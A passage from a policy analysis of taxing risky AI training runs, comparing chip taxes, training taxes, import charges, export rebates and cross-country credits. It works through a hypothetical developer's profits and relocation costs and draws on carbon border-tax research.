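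A chip tax is also poorly targeted. Burning a ton of fuel does the same climate damage whatever it is for, but a chip can train a dangerous model one month and run a translation app the next. Collecting $900m from a training run of 5 million chip-days would require a tax of $180 per chip-day. At that rate, the owner of a chip that lasts five years would owe about $330,000, several times the chip's price. If only one chip-day in 20 went into runs this dangerous and the government spread the charge over all chip-days, the tax would collect $45m from the dangerous run and the remaining $855m from other people's computing.

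The formula for splitting the carbon tax doesn't suit training either. It balances small changes in what people produce and buy, but a lost sale doesn't undo any training, and a training run moves entirely or not at all. Whether a developer moves a run depends on how much it would lose by leaving.

### The developer's choice with both taxes

With an import charge of $270m on models trained abroad, the hypothetical developer makes $430m if it leaves country A and $800m before tax if it stays. It therefore stays if an unrefunded training tax is at most $370m, the import charge plus the $100m cost of moving.

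That is more than the $100m A could collect without an import charge, or the $270m it would keep after a full export rebate.

The same rates work well on the ten developers with profits from $50m to $950m that each sell 70% of their output abroad.

| Policy in A | Runs stopped | Runs in A | Runs abroad | Revenue for A ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900m training tax only | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| $900m tax, import charge, full rebate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1,890 |
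| $900m tax, import charge, no rebate | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1,620 |
| $370m tax, import charge, no rebate | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2,220 |

The policy in the last row stops as many runs as any other and keeps the rest in A, where officials can inspect them. This advantage depends on A knowing how much it costs to move a run abroad. If moving cost $50m instead of $100m, only three runs would stop and the other seven would go abroad.

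Even with both taxes, A can't stop the training run in the main example. The developer can move its training abroad and stop selling in A. This costs it $100m for the move and $540m in lost sales, but it still makes $160m. A could raise the import charge to $540m and the training tax to $640m, but rates above these would not collect more or change the outcome.

Escaping both taxes would cost the developer $640m, which is $100m to move training plus the $540m it would give up by leaving A's market. To stop the run, that total would have to reach $800m. That would happen if moving cost $260m, or if A accounted for about 39% of sales instead of 30%. A country that can only close its market would need about 44%, so adding a training tax helps a little in this example. It would help much more where chip export controls or a shortage of foreign data centres made moving expensive.

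### AI proposals that could be combined

Most current AI tax proposals collect at a single point. Irwin and colleagues treat a tax on FLOP as an alternative to their token tax. They do describe a sequence of taxes, taken from Korinek and Lockwood, in which governments would rely on taxing consumption while people remain the main consumers. If AI systems came to produce and consume most of the economy's output, governments would have to decide how much to tax the AI capital itself. Irwin and colleagues deal only with the consumption stage and aim to protect public revenue.

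Senator Wyden's plan comes closer to a hybrid. If Congress extended the plan's rule for data centres in space to data centres in other countries, it would have both an unrefunded origin-based tax and an import charge.

Congress could also create a hybrid by passing Wyden's tax and Representative Casar's separately. At about 3% each, the two taxes would cost the hypothetical developer at most $84m, leaving $716m of profit.

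A better reason to combine taxes on AI is that training and use cause different harms. Two carbon taxes charge for the same ton, but a country could tax AI training for its risks and AI sales for misuse by customers. Each tax would also be easier to adjust as researchers learned more about the harm it was meant to cover.

### Taxed twice or not at all

When countries act separately, they can tax the same risk twice or not at all. Suppose country B's customers account for 20% of the hypothetical developer's sales, so their share of the $900m is $180m. The table shows how much the developer pays for that share if the country where it trains gives no refund on exports.

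| | B charges for its customers' share | B charges nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Training country taxes the run** | $360m, half to each country | $180m, all to the training country |
| **Training country has no tax** | $180m, all to B | $0 |

An export rebate would remove the double charge but leave B's share untaxed whenever B had no tax. A credit can solve both problems by making the developer pay for B's share once. The training country charges $900m for the whole run, minus whatever the developer has paid for the same risk in its customers' countries. It collects $720m if B collects $180m, and the full $900m if B collects nothing.

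The credit would also encourage other countries to introduce taxes. B could collect its $180m at no extra cost to the developer, because the money would otherwise go to the training country. A credit given by the customers' countries would have a similar effect on a training country with no tax. If A and B charged a total of $450m on models trained in country C, and credited tax paid there, C could introduce a $450m training tax and collect the money instead.

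The countries would have to agree on who collects first. If the training country subtracted B's $180m and B subtracted the training country's tax, neither would collect the $180m. It makes sense for the customers' country to collect first, since the developer can't avoid that tax by moving its computers. The training country would then collect the rest.

Credits can't help if neither country has a tax, and they don't stop a developer from leaving. Suppose A charges the full $900m with credits, and only A and B charge for models trained elsewhere. The developer could train in a country with no tax, pay $450m in import charges and $100m to move, and still make $250m. Moving would stay profitable unless countries that account for about 78% of its sales charged for their shares.

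Weisbach and colleagues suggest another approach when they consider a foreign country that already taxes carbon. If that country's taxes on extraction and consumption add up to the full harm, Home's best policy is to copy them. The tax on every ton is then, for example, $40 where companies extract it and $60 where people consume it, whichever countries those are. Countries could similarly agree to charge for 40% of AI training risk where the run takes place and 60% through sales. On B's $180m share, the training country would collect $72m and B would collect $108m. The developer would never pay twice, and would pay only part of the charge if only one of the two countries took part. No government would need to check what another had collected, but all of them would have to accept the same split.

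That checking could be the hardest part of a credit. Weisbach and Kortum point out that countries' climate policies mix taxes, subsidies and regulations, which can't easily be converted into a single carbon price. They expect any decision about whose policies are comparable to be political. AI policies would be just as hard to compare. A government might ask for credit for taxing data-centre electricity, requiring strict safety licences, or taking shares in the developer.

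Weisbach and Kortum also warn that exporters could disguise where goods came from by shipping them through a country with a high carbon tax and no border charge. A developer could do something similar by training a large model in a country with no tax, then using its answers to train a small model in a country with a high tax. If A exempted every model from the high-tax country, the developer would escape the charge on the large run. A should instead include the large run when calculating the charge and subtract only the tax the developer has paid.
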